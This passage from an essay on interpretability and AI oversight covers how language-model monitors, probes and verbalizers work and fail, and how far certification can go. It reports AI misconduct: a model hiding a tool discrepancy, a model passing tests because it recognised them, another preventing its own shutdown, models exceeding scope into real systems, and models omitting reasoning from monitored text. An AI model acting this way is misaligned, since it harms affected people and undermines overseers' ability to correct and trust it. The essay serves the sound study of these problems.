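Lek and colleagues also tested the four NLAs Anthropic had released for open models. One judge model chose the true continuation of a text from ten candidates, using only the NLA's description. Another split the description into separate claims and checked each one against the text the open model had read.

| Model described | Right continuation chosen | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text | Share of the description they take up |
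|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98.0% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96.6% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.2% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.0% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

So a description can be very informative even when most of its claims are unsupported. In one example, the text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave three names, all wrong.

The judge compared claims with the text, so these rates don't measure how often claims about the model's internal state are wrong. A correct report that the model planned to write "rabbit" could count as unsupported if the word had not yet appeared. But if an NLA invents names that anyone can check, its claims about beliefs and plans, which are much harder to check, deserve no more trust.

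More training may not make the descriptions more truthful. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models, unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims for the Claude models was substantial and stayed roughly flat. The models and judges differed, so both results may be right, but neither shows that better reconstruction reduces false claims. Lek and colleagues also cite a study by Zhang and Turner in which NLAs with different starting points reconstructed about equally well but differed in how plausible their claims were, so reconstruction error evidently does not determine a single correct description.

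Anthropic's researchers advise reading the descriptions for their themes rather than relying on single statements. Claims were more often true when they concerned a text's general subject rather than specific details, and when they recurred across neighboring tokens. The evidence for this comes from claims about the text, and nobody has shown that the advice works equally well for claims about a model's beliefs. Checking for repetition would also not catch a mistake that the verbalizer makes consistently.

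A description can also leave something out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point to backdoors, hidden behaviors that a particular trigger sets off. A model may be unable to describe its trigger, even though other methods can detect the trigger in its activations. So when a description doesn't mention a concept, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

### A readable summary and the parts beneath it

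These methods show that a coarse description can contain information about a model's internal state and can sometimes predict the effect of changing that state. Swapping "spider" for "ant" and editing "rabbit" into "mouse" are both the kind of intervention on a high-level variable that causal abstraction requires. The methods also make it easy to describe the same activation at several levels of detail, as a list of words, an answer about one property, or a paragraph.

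Nanda distinguishes between finding a model's variables and finding the algorithm that computes them, and places the J-lens in the first category. The residual stream illustrates this limit, because it is only a running total of what the network's parts add to it. If one part adds 3 along some direction and another adds 4, the total is 7, the same as if they had added 5 and 2. A lens or verbalizer that receives only the total cannot show which parts produced it or whether those parts form a module.

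The total also doesn't show which later parts will use the information. In the experiment with Spanish passages, "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often whether the model was naming the language or continuing the text, but changing it affected only the naming. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence of clearly separated modules outside the J-space. They did find that the network's weights amplify J-lens directions unusually strongly, and that some attention heads specialize in copying them between positions. This is evidence of a common format for sharing information, which many parts can use whether or not they are separate.

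Researchers have to return to finer methods to find the parts. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that instead of the tool's output. An attribution graph supported this account and supplied the missing steps. Latents for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, before it called the tool. At the final answer, they outweighed a latent for numbers ending in 92.

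## What the readings allow an overseer to conclude

When Anthropic's researchers studied the rigged code tool, they already knew which answer needed explaining, and they could check the NLA's account against an attribution graph. People who oversee AI systems often have less to go on. They might want to

- detect a known concern, such as requests for help with a cyberattack,
- investigate an incident that has already happened,
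- find a problem that nobody has thought of, or
- certify that a model has no serious problem.

A detector only has to respond to the right cases, and its users can measure how often it does so on examples with known answers. An investigator needs evidence that favors one of several possible explanations for a single event. Someone looking for unknown problems can tolerate many false leads if there is a way to check them. Certification requires the most evidence, because it is a claim about the whole model, including whatever the available methods cannot read.

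Current methods leave much of a model's activations unexplained. Even a dictionary of about a million latents left roughly 22% of the variance unexplained in one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Such gaps don't harm a cyberattack detector if the dictionary covers the model's representation of cyberattacks. An investigator can also use a partial account if it correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the relevant activations. But the dictionary could not support a claim that the model has no hidden goal, because such a goal might lie in the unexplained 22%.

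### Detecting a known concern

If labeled examples of the concern exist, the obvious tool is a linear probe. It computes w·h + b from an activation h, with w and b learned from the examples, and raises an alarm when the result is high enough. An alternative is to build the classifier from a few SAE latents. Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind expected this to work better on kinds of text missing from the training examples. They thought a classifier made of readable parts would respond to the concept itself and be less easily misled by accidental features of the examples.

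The team published its negative results in March 2025. That December, they wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the prediction seems to have been largely false. SAEs also did poorly at removing particular knowledge from a model (unlearning). As a result, the team gave SAE research a lower priority. Supervised methods also outperformed SAEs on AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for detecting concepts and steering models.

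One likely reason is that a probe can use any direction in the activation, including those that an SAE fails to reconstruct. A latent can also fail to activate on some inputs that its label describes, as happens in absorption. When someone already knows what to look for and has examples of it, using a dictionary adds a source of error without adding much information.

Labeled examples are not always available. Shone and Dunlap tested whether a model's own neurons could serve as detectors without further training. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on the passages that most activated them, automated descriptions of them, and the words the J-lens found in their outputs. In open-weight models, these neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.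 They steered the models' behavior about as well as trained methods did.

Neurons may therefore be most useful when a concern is new and nobody has collected examples yet. The results do not settle the dispute over whether neurons mix unrelated concepts, since a neuron can detect one concept well and still have a second, rare use.

A detector does not have to reflect how the model works. Sharkey and colleagues write that probes are limited because they detect correlations rather than variables the model uses, and because they need well-chosen data. For detection, a correlation is good enough if it persists in real use, but it may hold only in the test. Google DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model openly admits to lying. It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but fail to detect strategic deception.

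### Rare events and false alarms

Even a detector that does well on realistic tests can produce mostly false alarms, because serious misbehavior is rare. Let s be the share of bad cases that a monitor catches, f the share of harmless cases that set it off, and p the share of all cases that are bad. The share of its alarms that are right is then

sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

The table shows a hypothetical monitor that catches 95% of bad cases and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. Each row covers a million cases.

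| Share of cases that are bad | Bad cases caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 of 100 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 of 10,000 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1 in 10 | 95,000 of 100,000 | 9,000 | 91% |

In the top row, more than 99 alarms in 100 are false. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%. Confirming a rate that low requires tens of thousands of harmless examples. A monitor with a rate of 0.1%, which is ten times too high, would probably raise no false alarms in a test on only 300 harmless examples.

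The monitor in the top row is still useful. Reviewers who checked all its alarms would look at about 10,000 cases instead of a million and find 95 of the 100 bad ones. If a second monitor with the same error rates checked every alarm from the first, about 90 correct alarms and 100 false ones would remain, so nearly half would be correct. This assumes that the two monitors make their mistakes independently. Two probes trained on the same examples probably would not, but a probe on activations and a model that reads the transcript might come closer.

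The bottom row helps explain why the same tool can work so much better in an investigation. An investigator who already has reason to suspect a transcript starts from a much higher probability that something is wrong, so a positive reading is more likely to be correct.

If one case in 10,000 is bad and the monitor catches 95% of bad cases, a case that raises no alarm has only about a 1 in 200,000 chance of being bad. But five bad cases in every million still get through, and they may have something in common. The monitor could be missing one bad case in twenty at random, or it could be catching nineteen kinds of attack every time and always missing the twentieth.

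### Investigating an incident

In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described how, before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's rate of misbehavior on the company's existing alignment tests unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction for "this is a test" from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

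The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not improve on it. The researchers had a very incomplete understanding of the model's internals, but they had a definite hypothesis and a way to change the one thing it was about.

The 8% is harder to interpret, because subtracting a direction may disturb the model in other ways, which could themselves cause bad behavior. In related experiments, several directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it resort to blackmail. Removing the words "this is a test" from a model's reasoning evidently doesn't always change how it acts. An investigator who tried only one direction could have concluded either that removing them leads to bad behavior or that it doesn't.

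Some investigations need no access to a model's internals. Google DeepMind's team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes prevented its own shutdown while working through a list of math problems, even when explicitly asked to allow it. They read the model's written reasoning and found signs that it was simply confused, because it could not both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. When they rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, the model complied every time. The explanation had predicted the effect of a change, which is the same kind of evidence that a successful swap of activations provides, and it took far less work to get.

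Internal evidence matters more when the text leaves two explanations open. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. A model could have typed the same commands whether it believed the targets were simulated or knew they were real, but only in the second case would it have shown a willingness to harm real people.

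The setup is less of an excuse in another incident, because the testers had enabled internet access on purpose. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 test runs, affecting real people and organizations.

A method that is right 80% of the time on average leaves considerable doubt about what a model believed in any single transcript. Agreement between methods with different weaknesses, as in the case of the rigged code tool, is therefore stronger evidence than a fluent description from one of them.

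### Finding an unknown problem

A probe can find only what its training examples show, so unsupervised methods are well suited to finding representations nobody thought to look for, and Google DeepMind's team still considers SAEs a powerful tool for this. In one project the team supervised, researchers using SAEs to study false answers found latents that seemed to respond only to people and things the model knew facts about. They hadn't set out to look for such a representation, but once they had found it, they could test it by strengthening latents of this kind. Doing so could make the model invent an answer where it would have said "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to an easy question.

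Shone and Dunlap searched differently, by comparing each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. Their models had deliberately been given hidden behaviors by researchers. Some had backdoors, while others had become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow task or had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The neurons helped an auditor find these behaviors. They also found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had, which should make the changes easier to interpret, because a neuron's meaning in the original model is still a guide to its role in the new one.

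In all such tests, someone has planted the problem. Success therefore shows that a method can find a problem of that type, and the rate of success shows how much to make of a search that finds nothing. In Anthropic's auditing game, agents with natural language autoencoders but no training data found the hidden goal at most 15% of the time. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has such a goal, and a similar agent, which never reports a goal that does not exist, finds nothing. The chance falls only to

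(0.10 × 0.85) / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90) = 8.6%

The 10% is invented, but the calculation would look much the same with other starting values. A tool that finds one hidden goal in seven is useful for finding problems, but when it finds none, that is very weak evidence that none exist.

### Certifying that no problem exists

Anthropic's search for incidents like the four described above shows how hard it is to establish that something is absent, even when searching transcripts rather than a model's internals. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and reported three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts in which Claude had also had internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The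 wider search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

This is good evidence, but finding all four known cases is a weak test of the search. A search that missed half of such incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen, and the known incidents may have been the easiest to find. Searching the transcripts was also simpler than certifying a model, because the transcripts are a finite record of things that happened, whereas a model's tendencies include its responses to inputs nobody has tried.

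Testing a model on many inputs gives only limited assurance. If it misbehaves on a share r of inputs, the chance of seeing no misbehavior in n independent tests is (1 − r)ⁿ. This is about 5% when r = 3/n, so a clean record on 10,000 tests suggests at most about three failures in 10,000. At that rate, a model that handles ten million requests a day could still fail 3,000 times daily. Even this conclusion requires that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. Sonnet 4.5's score of 0% shows how the second condition can fail. The UK government's AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

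Reading a model's internals can more easily refute a claim that something is absent from the model than support it. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had been through unlearning meant to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. The models scored lower on tests of that knowledge, and someone who saw only the scores might have certified that it was gone. But the models' neurons suggested that most of the unlearning methods had hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. This was enough to cast doubt on the claim that the knowledge was gone, but no comparable piece of evidence could have proved that claim.

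AI companies nevertheless have to judge whether their models are safe enough to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive. It gives four kinds of support: experience with earlier Anthropic models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the way the company trained these models, and the results of its alignment assessment. Anthropic judges such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each of these alone, and "very unlikely" based on all four combined.

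Combining evidence in this way is reasonable, but it helps only to the extent that the separate arguments could not all fail for the same reason. Evaluation awareness could be such a reason. If models hide bad behavior when they recognize a test, both the assessment of the current models and the record of the earlier ones could be too favorable. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that models have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes. It makes a more modest claim about misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, saying that the expected harm is low and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe, but not that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist.

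Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for the evaluation organization METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the success of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

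Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They judge the risk to be low because the model's capabilities are limited. That argument gets weaker with each more capable model, and evidence about the model's goals or internal workings would then have to replace it.

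### Less reasoning in plain view

Much of today's oversight relies on text. Developers commonly have one language model review another's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The institute warned in May 2026 that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make systems monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

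One of these properties is that a model needs to write out its reasoning to solve hard problems. The institute's researchers gave models math problems without letting them write any working, and measured difficulty by how long a strong competition student would need. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model had reached about six minutes. A monitor that reads the chain of thought could therefore miss much longer reasoning than before.

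Recent models also have more control over what they write than older ones. They were better at leaving certain content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they still found it hard to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网科技 notes that the models were following explicit instructions in these tests, and that the institute gave no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use. The results therefore show that models can do this, but not whether they do it unprompted.

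OpenAI's own tests gave similar results. The trade publication The Stack reports that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra includes a review in which the institute confirmed that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The institute still considers monitoring useful and says that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

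Reading activations is one of those other methods. It has an advantage here because a model that solves a problem without writing anything still has to represent the intermediate steps somewhere. The J-lens revealed such unwritten steps in short arithmetic problems, but forty minutes' worth of mathematics involves many more steps, and the J-lens does not show how the steps are related.

### Whether to aim for complete understanding

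Researchers disagree about how to respond to these limits. The more ambitious strategy is to reverse-engineer the whole network. Elhage and colleagues (2021), as recounted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), compared this to a programmer reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program. They thought that success could offer a more systematic way to explain known safety problems, identify new ones and perhaps anticipate those of models that do not exist yet.

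The main argument for this strategy is that it could support certification. A person who understood every mechanism in a network could work out what it would do on untested inputs, without knowing in advance what form a problem might take. The model's ability to recognize tests would also matter much less. Cammarata gives a current reason for optimism. If a network's own neurons are legible, researchers can study the network without first untangling it, and AI agents can run the experiments at a scale that people could not.

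Google DeepMind's team came to the opposite conclusion about where most researchers should put their effort. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes partial progress and says that near-complete reverse-engineering still seems far off. The reconstruction errors of sparse dictionaries show no sign of going away. Networks can compensate for a removed part, which makes interventions hard to interpret. Modern models also work through long chains of reasoning, call tools and hold extended conversations, so there is much more to explain than a single prediction. Inherently interpretable models show no sign of becoming cheap enough to compete with the best ordinary ones.

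The team now starts from a safety problem and picks a task that measures progress on it, such as finding a hidden goal that other researchers have planted. They try the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the chain of thought. They spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity in SAEs, but say they learned far more about SAEs from trying to use them. Nanda was blunter in an interview with Robert Wiblin, who says in his introduction that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. In their own post, the team call full reverse-engineering one bet among several, and they don't rule out its success or ask anyone to stop.

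Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction. Its main aim used to be to understand neural networks fully through their components. It now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at different levels of abstraction (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Lindsey gives several reasons. Researchers need to understand and catch misaligned behavior that is already occurring, and to anticipate how training will affect future models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss more. Investigations such as those into the cybersecurity incidents also often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

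Another reason was that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to reach, while translating internal activity into text has proved tractable. Anthropic now uses tools of this kind in some of the monitors it runs on its production models, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. This is consistent with the many false details in the descriptions that natural language autoencoders produce. A monitor built on them can still be useful if it sometimes detects a problem that left no trace in the text the model wrote and if other checks do not depend on it.

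One objection to the new direction is that important discoveries often come from curiosity, before anyone can say what they will be good for. A field that funds only work with a foreseeable use within a few years may never find the theory it needs. The Google DeepMind team replies that researchers easily fool themselves without regular tests against reality, and that even long projects usually break down into shorter steps whose success they can check. The team also gives extra weight to the possibility that very advanced AI arrives within two to five years, in which case slower research would come too late.

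The disagreement is partly about how much assurance society will need. If developers can rely on several imperfect safeguards, each catching some of what the others miss, then better detectors and faster investigations reduce the risk directly. But developers may eventually have to show that a very capable model has no dangerous goal, which neither team has a method for today. In that case, partial methods may not be enough however much they improve, and somebody would have to continue the slower work.
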